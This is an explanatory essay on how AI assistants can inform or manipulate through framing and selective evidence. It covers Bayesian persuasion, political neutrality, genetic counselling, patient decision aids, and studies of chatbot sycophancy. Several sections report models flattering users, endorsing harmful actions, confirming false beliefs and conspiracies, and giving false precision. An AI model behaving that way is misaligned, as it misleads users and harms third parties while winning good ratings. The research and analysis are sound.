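A shop's AI assistant could use the same method to sell laptops. It would choose a check that nearly always comes out well for a suitable laptop and fairly often for an unsuitable one, then report the result honestly. Customers can protect themselves somewhat by requiring more certainty before they buy. Likewise, if the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and 30 of those defendants would be guilty.

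Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the speaker can't conceal a result once he has it, but an assistant that searches the web can leave out what it finds, and its users usually don't know how it searched. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) makes clear that the theory concerns people who understand how the information was produced, which few users of a chat assistant do.

The example shows that truthfulness isn't enough, but it doesn't show that every answer persuades through bias. The judge has no biases. The prosecutor steers her by choosing what to investigate, and he wants something other than the right verdict. If he wanted the right verdict too, he would investigate thoroughly.

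### Explaining and manipulating

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that even an AI with good motives would behave much like a manipulator. If it knows far more than you do and wants to tell you something important, it will simplify, leave out details (including some that are arguably relevant), stress whatever helps you follow and play down whatever would confuse you, as a clever manipulator would. We can't tell the two apart by checking whether what they say is true, because someone can mislead you with the whole truth by choosing the order in which they present it. Armstrong concludes that the only difference seems to be whether you end up understanding the situation better.

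He thinks this makes it harder to train a model not to manipulate. Understanding is hard to measure, and a developer who rewards the model for improving users' understanding is training it to produce a particular state of mind in them, which was the original worry.

Armstrong is right that explanation and manipulation can use the same techniques, but better understanding doesn't seem to be quite the right test for telling them apart. An honest explanation can leave someone more confused, and nobody would call a bad teacher a manipulator for that reason alone. Conversely, the prosecutor's investigation improves the judge's understanding on average, reducing the mean squared error of her estimate of guilt from 0.21 to 0.15. By Armstrong's test he has explained something to her, even though he designed the whole investigation to get convictions.

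One could fix the test by asking whether the listener understands as much as they could have for the same effort. The prosecutor would then fail it, since a thorough investigation was available. But every short answer leaves something out, so we would also need to know which omissions are acceptable. It seems simpler to look at why the speaker made those choices, as Klenk does. A teacher who simplifies so that students can follow the reasons isn't careless about reasons. But this only partly answers the worry about training, because a developer can't infer a model's motives from a single explanation.

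Armstrong doesn't think the situation is hopeless. Although he sees no boundary between manipulation and explanation, he does distinguish explanation from extreme manipulation. Developers could ban certain practices, and a system whose values were closer to ours would have less reason to manipulate us. This would help by making manipulation rarer and milder, but it wouldn't eliminate it.

### Can a speaker choose a frame fairly?

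The easiest reply to the impossibility argument is that framing is unavoidable but isn't therefore manipulation. A doctor who tells a patient about surgery has to describe the risk somehow, and she does nothing wrong merely by choosing a wording. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't justify every choice of frame. If the doctor knows that mortality figures push people towards radiation, and uses them because the radiation unit has empty slots, she can't excuse herself by saying that she had to use some figures. A developer who wants a model never to manipulate therefore still needs an acceptable way for it to choose between frames.

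One suggestion is to show both framings, which assumes that a neutral choice is possible. Druckman treats this as the neutral case in *Evaluating framing effects*. He gave some people the disease problem in both formats and argued that their answers show what people prefer when no particular frame is affecting them. If he were right, this would be very useful, because it's hard to identify manipulation without knowing what people would have preferred otherwise, as he notes in his paper on citizen competence.

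Two frames may not cancel out. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, another study of treatment choices, compared people who saw survival rates, mortality rates or both. People who saw survival rates, whether alone or with mortality rates, were more inclined towards surgery than those who saw only mortality rates. This may be because survival rates barely distort people's choices while mortality rates distort them a lot, or because people pay more attention to survival even when they see both.

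Showing both frames also deals only with wording. In the lung cancer figures, radiation looks better after one year (77 alive against 68) and surgery looks better after five (34 against 22). An assistant that gave only one of these comparisons could still steer the patient, even if it presented that comparison in both frames. It should give both comparisons, but side effects, costs and the patient's age also matter, and a patient can read only so much. Doctors, librarians and others who inform people professionally have practices for choosing what to include, but they too have to leave some information out.

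Another suggestion is to use whichever frame gives people the most accurate picture. This accepts that frames differ in their effects but denies that all of them work through bias, since a good frame can correct one. Tversky and Kahneman found a striking case. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

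Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, and only 3% chose the risky gain with the sure loss. But if you add up the outcomes, the first combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The second gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it's better either way. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose the better option.

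An assistant that adds up the figures influences its user a great deal, but it's hard to see why anyone would object. The same is true of giving the starting risk along with a relative reduction. A developer can test for this kind of accuracy by asking users afterwards what they think the risk is.

Accuracy doesn't help with the disease problem, because people in both groups could correctly report that 200 would live and 400 would die, and they would still disagree about what to do. The best available standard here is probably what the listener would endorse on reflection. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) similarly suggest that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem.

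This standard also implies that some choices of frame can be neutral, in the sense that a frame is acceptable if it leads people where their own reflection would. It works well for the two bets, since people were very surprised to learn what they had chosen and presumably wouldn't defend it. In the disease problem, people who reflect can see that their two answers conflict, but not which one to give up. Some may decide that certainty matters when lives are at stake, and others that they should gamble on saving everybody. An assistant that has to predict how a user would settle this could easily get it wrong, and a persuasive one could also influence the user's reflection.

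In such cases an assistant could point out the conflict and leave the choice to the user. Its explanation would also be framed, but the user would at least know that the wording mattered. Most advice can't be given without a frame. A model could still follow a rule against choosing a frame because of the way it will push someone, though people may not always be able to tell whether it has.

### Approximate neutrality

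People most often want AI systems to be neutral about politics, where it's also hardest to agree on what neutrality means. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no choice is neutral in politics. A moderate answer isn't neutral, they argue, because moderation is itself a political position. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even stating a fact can favour one side. If someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the system replies that the current share is 30%, it can seem to endorse 30%.

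"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" argues that developers should still try to approximate neutrality even though they can't fully achieve it. It borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight techniques.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users learn nothing, and refusing only one side's questions is biased |
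| Avoidance | The system says something related without answering | It can confuse people or hint at an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and answers get long |
| Output transparency | The system labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and comparable topics alike | It can't tailor its advice to the user |
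| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different biases | Contradictory answers confuse people, and some systems may be unsafe |

Some of these approaches are closer to neutrality than others. Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral, since agreeing with each user's politics is very close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. Labels are more honest, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can sway people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. Presenting several views is probably the most useful approach for contested questions, though it can mislead if a weak view gets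 the same space as a strong one.

Uniform neutrality is the easiest kind to check. A tester can ask the same question while posing as a user in a liberal state and then in a conservative one, or ask about Donald Trump and then Barack Obama, and compare the answers. This catches unequal treatment, but a model could still slant its answers the same way for everyone.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which techniques language models were already using. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since replaced. Their prompts included 150 political questions, each worded in 20 ways. They wanted the models to answer these by presenting several views or labeling their bias. GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Llama did so in about 8%.

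The models could also be too even-handed. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 questions that they thought deserved a direct answer, all about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Not answering directly is a failing only if one agrees that these questions have a right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of the desired response was subjective.

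The 99.3% figure is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about framing than it seems. GPT-4o did the labelling, including for its own answers, and the agreement rate was 75% in a small sample that two people checked. More importantly, an answer could count as presenting several views regardless of which view it put first or how warmly it described each one. The other 0.7%, about 20 answers to the 3,000 prompts, did something else. Fisher and colleagues note that because language models generate text partly at random, even a model that was neutral on average could be biased in a particular answer.

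## What it takes for people to inform without persuading

Several professions have tried to inform people without pushing them towards a choice. Their aim is stricter than avoiding manipulation, because it also rules out rational persuasion. Still, these professions provide the best evidence of how close people can get to never manipulating others when they try.

### More than not lying

In *Cargo Cult Science*, his 1974 commencement speech at Caltech, the physicist Richard Feynman described an advertisement claiming that Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. This is true, but at the right temperature no oil soaks through food, and at another temperature they all do, including Wesson. The advertisement was paltering, and Feynman proposed adding the missing fact.

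Adding a missing fact takes work, because somebody has to know it and think of including it. Feynman wanted scientists to go well beyond not lying, in "a kind of leaning over backwards". He thought they should report anything that might make their result wrong, including other possible explanations and facts that don't fit their theory, and should decide to publish a result before they know how it will come out. He expected the same honesty towards the public. A friend who worked on cosmology was going on the radio and wondered how to explain the practical applications of his work. Feynman told him there weren't any. The friend replied that if he said so, they wouldn't get support for more research, which Feynman thought was "kind of dishonest".

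The friend knew what he stood to lose, but people often don't notice that they want a particular answer. Feynman's best example involves no dishonesty. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later physicists got numbers that were a little higher, then a little higher again, until they reached the right one. According to Feynman, physicists looked for a mistake when their number was far above Millikan's and didn't look so hard when it was close to his. Someone writing about a medical treatment can easily do the same by checking only the studies with unwelcome results for flaws.

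Feynman's standard, "to try to give all of the information", suits a scientific paper better than a conversation with a patient, who can take in only part of the information.

### Genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors help people understand inherited conditions and decide, for example, whether to have a test. Their profession has a principle of not steering people, called non-directiveness. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* traces it to the United States at the end of the 1960s, when counsellors wanted to distance themselves from paternalistic medicine and eugenics. The principle is now part of Swiss law, although it has no agreed definition. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* reports that, of the 31 Polish geneticists who answered when asked to define it, 21 mentioned giving patients full and true information and 21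 mentioned having no influence on their decisions, two aims that can conflict.

*Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling* (Michie, Bron and colleagues, 1997) examined how directive counsellors are in practice by rating transcripts of 131 real consultations. On average, each consultation contained 5.8 pieces of advice, 5.8 statements that evaluated what patients did, thought or felt, and 1.7 that selectively encouraged some of those things. None of the 11 counsellors described their own style as "not at all" directive. Half of the patients who faced a decision felt that the counsellor had steered them.

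These numbers don't show that the counsellors manipulated anyone. Suggesting that a patient talk to her sister about a test would presumably count as advice, and few people would object to it. The more worrying result is that the three measures of directiveness were unrelated. How directive a counsellor claimed to be didn't predict the transcript ratings, and neither predicted whether patients felt steered. With so few counsellors, the study could have missed a weak link, but it doesn't support the idea that people can tell when they are steering someone.

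Counselling training didn't obviously help either, since counsellors who had received it were more likely to make evaluative statements. Counsellors also gave more advice to patients of lower socioeconomic status and to those who seemed very concerned, perhaps because they thought these patients needed more help.

Patients often ask for direction. In *'It's a nightmare'*, an interview study about sequencing children's genomes, German and Swiss professionals described parents who asked, "What would you do?" Some professionals never answered. Others did if the parents seemed very helpless, and some told them what other parents had chosen, which can still influence parents because people tend to follow others. *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China* reports that trainees thought guidance was crucial when they played patients but were reluctant to give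 any when they played professionals.

*Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* cites two further reasons to doubt that counsellors can be fully non-directive. Counsellors have more power than their clients, and the way they frame information can steer a client even when they don't intend it.

*Psychological aspects of genetic counseling. VII. Thoughts on directiveness* treats both directive and non-directive counselling as strategies of persuasion. Directive counsellors try to influence what patients do, and non-directive ones try to influence how patients think. This seems right, and it gives counsellors a more realistic goal than informing without any persuasion. A counsellor who gets a frightened couple to consider what they care about has influenced them, but by helping them reason.

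### Patient decision aids

The writers of a patient decision aid can revise and test their wording beforehand, whereas a counsellor has to find the right words on the spot. An aid is usually a leaflet, video or website about a medical choice. At a minimum, it states what the decision is, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them.

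*International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, by Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), is the latest update to the international quality criteria for these aids. The 202 people who voted on the changes came from 26 countries and included patients, health professionals, researchers and policy makers. A change needed 66% agreement in each of these four groups.

Seven criteria define what counts as a decision aid. For instance, it has to list all the options, including doing nothing where relevant. Another seven are essential "to reduce the risk of harmful bias". An aid must use the best available evidence and cite it, present good and bad features in a balanced way, and describe how potential users helped develop it. It must also give its date, update policy and funding source. Aids about screening tests have to meet three more criteria.

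Stacey and colleagues list many other criteria as desirable but not essential. These include giving both survival and death rates, describing the uncertainty around a probability (which used to be essential), showing that undecided patients found the aid balanced, and avoiding money from anyone who stands to gain from patients' choices. A drug company could therefore pay for an aid that shows only survival rates, and the aid could meet every essential criterion as long as it named the company and was otherwise balanced. The essential criteria are a fairly weak safeguard here, given how differently people choose when they see death rates.

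*Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* examined 51 aids and found that only 24 met all seven essential criteria. Only 76% named their source of funding and 67% gave an update policy, but 96% met the criterion for balance, which is much harder to judge. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* describes an aid that did better. Its team checked the aid themselves and reported that it met all 14 qualifying and essential criteria, along with 41 of the 46 desirable ones. The other five didn't apply.

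Informing people without persuading them takes a lot of time. *Launching a virtual decision lab* reports that the developers of one web-based decision aid for patients went through six rounds of revision over six months before trying it in a clinic. The presentation of options, risks and benefits drew the most comments, and patients asked for a different order and clearer wording. *A systematic development process for patient decision aids* describes this kind of testing as standard. Developers try a prototype on patients and clinicians, revise it, and then test it in ordinary use.

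A balanced decision aid can become outdated as the evidence changes, and then steer patients away from a good treatment by not mentioning it. *Systematic Review of Patient Decision Aids for Stroke Prevention Therapy* looked at aids for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Only three of the studies it covered used an aid that included the newer blood thinners.

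Decision aids inform people. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combines the results of 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. Compared with people who received usual care, those who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately. They were also 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Both groups regretted their decisions about equally. Using an aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half, so nearly all the extra work falls on the people who make the aids.

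It's less clear how well the aids avoid steering patients. Usual care could mean general information or nothing, so even a slanted aid could improve patients' knowledge by comparison. The most relevant result comes from 21 trials that checked whether informed patients chose what fitted their values. Patients who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely to do so, though the reviewers had only moderate confidence in this figure. An aid that asks patients what matters to them might also influence their answers.

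### Balance, trust and influence

In 2020 Michael Blastland and colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence in general. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise them as follows:

- Inform, and don't try to persuade.
- Give the benefits and the harms, but don't pretend that the evidence is evenly split when it isn't.
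- Disclose uncertainties.
- State how good the evidence is.
- Correct misconceptions that people are likely to meet.

People may distrust a text if the writer admits its weaknesses. Kerr and colleagues tested this in April 2021 on British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. One group of 977 read a shortened version of the National Health Service's web page, which encouraged them to get vaccinated and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another group of 982 read a version rewritten to follow all five rules. Neither group learned who had produced the text.

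People rated the persuasive text 5.28 for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7 and the balanced text 5.39, but the difference was not significant. People who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, and it made them less angry. Only the most enthusiastic 14% found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. People were equally willing to be vaccinated whichever text they read.

A second experiment, with 1,034 people, compared two texts about building a nuclear power station. This time people trusted the balanced text more overall (4.92 against 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text were more supportive of building the power station. Kerr and colleagues can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it, because they didn't measure support beforehand. Either way, an organisation that wanted the power station would have had more support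 if it used the persuasive text, even though people trusted that text less.

The rewriting also lengthened the vaccine text from 289 words to 542, and people found it slightly more effort to read. Balance doesn't always require more words, since the balanced nuclear text was no longer than the persuasive one, but the writers had to cut other material to make room for the drawbacks.

The experiments have limits. Both persuasive texts argued in favour of something, and a skilled copywriter could have made either one more persuasive. Because Kerr and colleagues changed everything at once, we don't know which changes mattered. Nobody in the experiments read a text that gave all the recommended information and then openly recommended a choice, which is what many people want from a doctor.

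### Rewriting a recommendation

Suppose a leaflet recommends a tablet that lowers the risk of a stroke over five years from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100. The tablet and all the figures are imaginary, but most of the changes follow those that Kerr and colleagues made to the vaccine text. The persuasive version has 43 words:

> Don't let a stroke take your independence. This safe and effective tablet cuts your risk of stroke by a third, and thousands of people like you already take it. A few may notice mild dizziness. Speak to your doctor today about getting started.

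An informative version might read:

> This leaflet is meant to help you decide whether to take a tablet that lowers the risk of stroke. You can also wait or decide against it. Out of 1,000 people like you who don't take the tablet, about 30 have a stroke within five years and 970 don't. Out of 1,000 who take it, about 20 have a stroke and 980 don't. That is about 10 fewer strokes, but the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 17. About 100 in 1,000 people who take the tablet feel dizzy, compared with 40 in 1,000 who take a dummy pill. These figures come from one trial of 8,000 people, half of whom took the tablet. Few of the 8,000 were over 75, and nobody knows how well the tablet works after five years. The effect stops when you stop taking it, so one course doesn't give lasting protection. How much does a smaller chance of a stroke matter to you, compared with taking a tablet every day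 and perhaps feeling dizzy?

| Persuasive version | Change | What the writer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Speak to your doctor today about getting started" | Presents a choice, including waiting or refusing | Notice that they want the reader to say yes |
| "By a third" | Gives the risk with and without the tablet | Find the starting risk |
| Mentions only strokes | Also counts the people who don't have one | Give both frames |
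| "A few may notice mild dizziness" | Says how many, and compares them with people on a dummy pill | Find the side-effect figures, and drop "mild" unless the trial measured it |
| "Safe and effective" | Gives a range, the size of the trial and what it didn't cover | Look for weaknesses in the evidence |
| No mention of how long the effect lasts | Corrects a misconception | Ask patients what they believe about the tablet |
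| "Thousands of people like you" and "take your independence" | Cuts both | Accept a duller text |

The new version is four times as long as the old one, and only a few of the changes are stylistic. Writing it requires looking up the starting risk, the rate of dizziness and the size of the trial, because the old text doesn't give them.

The rewrite isn't perfectly neutral either. It describes the benefit before the side effect, and a reader who stops halfway will learn only about strokes. Cutting the line about independence may also have gone too far. Strokes leave some people unable to live alone, and a reader who doesn't know this can't weigh the numbers properly. A better version would plainly describe what it is like to live with the effects of a stroke and with the dizziness.

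The writer needs to test the leaflet on people who haven't made up their minds, because rereading it can't settle these questions. The test should ask them how many strokes the tablet prevents and whether they felt pushed. If most of them think the tablet prevents a stroke in a third of the people who take it, the leaflet has failed, even though every sentence in it is accurate.

### What carries over to a model

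A language model could do some of this work. It can draft an answer, check it against a list and revise it in much less time than a team needs for one round of comments, and it doesn't get tired or bored. If it can search the medical literature, it can include a drug that regulators approved only last year. A developer could also have it look for flaws in every study it cites, whether or not the result is welcome. Millikan's successors failed to do this.

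A model that learned to write partly from advertisements is likely to produce a common phrase like "safe and effective", and may not flag it when rereading. A model also has no salary or shares to declare as a conflict of interest. Its closest equivalent is its training, which may have favoured answers that people liked, and it can't necessarily report how that affected it.

A chat assistant also often can't tell what the reader understood. A counsellor can see that a patient looks confused, and the developers of a decision aid can watch people use it before releasing it. The assistant writes a new answer for each user and sees only what the user types next, which may be "thanks" or nothing. It could ask users to explain the risk in their own words, which might be worth the trouble for a decision about surgery, but few people would put up with it for everyday questions. Developers can test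 samples of answers on volunteers, but most answers will reach users untested.

Finally, a recheck needs a criterion, and some criteria are easy to apply. A model can check whether its answer gives the starting risk, mentions the option of doing nothing and says how many people get side effects, and a developer could probably make these omissions rare. It is much harder to judge whether the answer as a whole favours one option. The raters of the counselling transcripts had a written definition of directiveness, and their agreement was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Michie and colleagues considered this satisfactory, but the ratings didn't predict which patients felt steered. A model could check every answer against the same definition and still miss many that users would complain about.

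## Why users prefer answers that persuade or flatter them

Users often don't complain about answers that flatter or steer them, and many rate these answers above more impartial ones. In 2021 Beth Barnes could only guess what users would like, but researchers have since tested this, mostly by studying sycophancy.

Sycophancy isn't manipulation on every definition, but it comes close on Klenk's, for the same reason as indiscriminate praise.

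### How strong is the preference?

Chat assistants often agree with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and found that they endorsed what users had done 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case the top answer was that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of actions that could harm someone, such as deceiving a partner.

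These figures have limitations. For the harmful actions, Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user did. For the Reddit posts, they chose disputes where the forum had condemned the poster, so any model that disagreed with the forum counted as sycophantic, even if it had a good reason. Still, the forum is unlikely to have been wrong half the time.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to see how people react. In one, 804 people imagined being the poster in one of four disputes and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table compares the results for the agreeing and disagreeing models.

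| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

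So people preferred the model that made them less willing to repair a relationship, but the comparison model disapproved of everyone. Some of these people had presumably behaved well, because the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. A model that condemns everybody is as careless about reasons as one that approves of everybody, and it isn't surprising that people like it less.

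Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to talk briefly with three assistants about a personal matter. One agreed with them, one challenged them, and one offered several perspectives without taking a side. The assistants were unlabeled and came in random order. When people chose which one to continue with, 54.6% picked the one that agreed, well above the third expected by chance, though nearly half preferred one of the others.

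The harm from an agreeing assistant also looks smaller when the comparison is with a neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with an agreeing assistant didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant did. The results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, because the two studies didn't measure quite the same things. But some of the difference in the table may come from the disapproving model.

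People may also be satisfied with the amount of agreement they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, and two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The fourth, "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. On a test where a simulated user repeatedly pushed for another answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

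About 400 people then used one of the four versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default. They didn't rate the two sycophantic versions higher than the default, though with only about 50 people per version in each task, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small difference. The default was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

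These people noticed that the assistant kept disagreeing with them, but they weren't knowingly rejecting accuracy. They never saw the test scores, and there is no agreed right answer about the four-day week.

Paid volunteers may not behave like ordinary users, so ratings from everyday conversations are useful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but at 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 daily.

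Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because users choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who comes to Claude for comfort might rate any reply highly if it is kind. But Sharma and colleagues point out that if users had noticed the risk and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower, and they weren't.

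### Agreement feels like accuracy

People may prefer answers that agree with them partly because they take agreement as a sign that the assistant is right. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the agreeing and disagreeing models as "objective", "fair" and "honest" about equally often. They apparently thought the agreeing model was giving them an outside opinion.

It's partly reasonable to trust an adviser more when he agrees with you. If you have good grounds for a belief, an adviser who shares it is more likely to be competent than one who doesn't. But his agreement is informative only if he would have disagreed had you been wrong. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a study by Sun and Wang (2026), the researchers instructed a chatbot to agree with whatever one man said about driverless cars. He noticed that it was agreeing with him and concluded that he must be making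 good points.

Even someone who reasons perfectly can make this mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works out what happens when a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess instead of the truth.

Suppose there is a hidden rule, "even numbers up to 100", but you suspect that it is "multiples of four up to 100". You think the two are equally likely and ask a chatbot for numbers that follow the rule. It wants to fit your guess, so it gives you 12, 40 and 64. There are 25 multiples of four up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so each example has a probability of 1/25 if your guess is right and 1/50 if the true rule is. Each one therefore doubles the odds in favour of your guess, and after three the odds are 8 to 1:

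P(your guess | three examples) = 8 / (8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

You are now almost 90% sure of something false. Your arithmetic was correct, but you assumed the chatbot was picking its examples at random from the numbers that fit the true rule. If it had been, there would have been a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the three wasn't a multiple of four, which would have led you to drop your guess.

The same paper tested this on people trying to discover a rule about numbers. Those who got random examples that followed the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses.

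According to Naveed and Fain, an experiment by Rathje and colleagues found that talking politics with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain's own results are less dramatic. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, but the objective version was more likely than the default to make them less confident, which could be one reason they enjoyed it less.

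### Confidence and detail

Most people ask a chat assistant something because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily check what it tells them. They have to judge the answer by what they can see, such as whether it is fluent, detailed and confidently worded. Good answers often have these features, but a wrong answer can have all of them too.

There is less direct evidence for this explanation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 and showed them 11 pairs of replies, each with one reply that used a manipulative tactic and one that didn't. One manipulative reply padded its explanation of a simple programming error. Only 19 people noticed anything wrong with it, and some of the others took its length for thoroughness.

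In another pair of replies, the user wanted an estimate of their IQ. One participant, who said she knew very little about AI, would have believed the flattering reply that she was in the top 1 or 2%. A second participant didn't entirely believe the number but still preferred it to a cautious reply, because she wanted an exact answer, which an honest assistant can't give.

False precision also appeared in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined how Claude might distort users' beliefs and found that the most common way was to validate what they already thought. The second most common was to be far too specific about things it couldn't know. For example, an assistant might tell someone there is an 80% chance an ex-partner still has feelings for them.

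However, people don't trust every confident answer. In the interviews, 29 of the 34 people recognised that a chatbot's claim to be a licensed counsellor was false, and some suspected that a list of academic references was invented, often because a chatbot had given them fake references before. So a confident tone is probably most persuasive when nothing about the answer looks odd. The interviews also can't show how much trust a confident tone adds by itself, because the paired replies differed in other ways. To measure that, researchers would have to give people the same claims in confident and cautious wording, and compare how much people trust each version with how often the claims are true.

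In their experiment with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the model's reply separately from its judgement. Some people read a reply that sounded like a close friend, and others read the same judgement in a more mechanical style. The friendly style affected how people saw the model but not how far they thought they were in the right, which depended on whether the model took their side.

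### The pleasure comes before the cost

Agreement feels good immediately, while any harm it does usually comes later. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an assistant that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral, and others used no assistant. After each conversation, people whose assistant agreed with them felt better and more understood than people with the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful.

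Over the three weeks, people with the agreeing assistant were also less satisfied with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral assistant. They didn't spend less time with others, but the assistant had probably raised their expectations. People with the neutral assistant felt clearly more understood by other people than by the AI, whereas those with the agreeing one felt almost equally understood by both.

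A drop of 0.19 points is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues treated this measure as exploratory. But users would find it almost impossible to connect such an effect to its cause. Someone who feels slightly let down by a friend on Saturday has no reason to blame the assistant that was understanding on Thursday. Developers train models on ratings given at the end of a conversation, which reflect the user's pleasure but not the later disappointment.

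Persuasive or flattering answers can also harm people other than the user. If an assistant talks a man out of apologising to his sister, she doesn't get an apology and has no say in how the conversation is rated.

Sharma and colleagues studied conversations after which users appeared to have acted on what was said or come to believe something false. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations like these got far fewer thumbs up than average, as did those where users had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs.

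Sharma and colleagues found low ratings in cases where an assistant had led users astray, but this doesn't show that users generally mark an assistant down once they find out. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these cases, so low ratings were to be expected. The researchers would probably have missed a case where a message damaged a relationship and the user never came back to complain.

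The results for false beliefs are more worrying. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more thumbs up than average. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and had ended relationships or sent angry messages as a result. Most still believed what they had told Claude and it had confirmed, so they found it very helpful and didn't blame it for the harm they had already suffered.

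### Some of it deserves to be popular

People also like persuasive answers for good reasons. A clear explanation is more convincing than a muddled one because people can follow it, as they could when Tversky and Kahneman added up the two bets for them.

Feeling understood has value too. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral assistant. Participants rated the agreeing assistant higher for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. So people who choose an agreeing assistant may not feel they are missing any information, though they can't know what it left out.

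In the email task, the more pleasant assistants did no measurable harm. Naveed and Fain had another model grade the final drafts without showing it which version of the assistant had helped, and the drafts were about equally good across versions. If two assistants lead to equally good emails, it makes sense to prefer the polite one. This wouldn't hold when the user is badly wrong and needs to be told.

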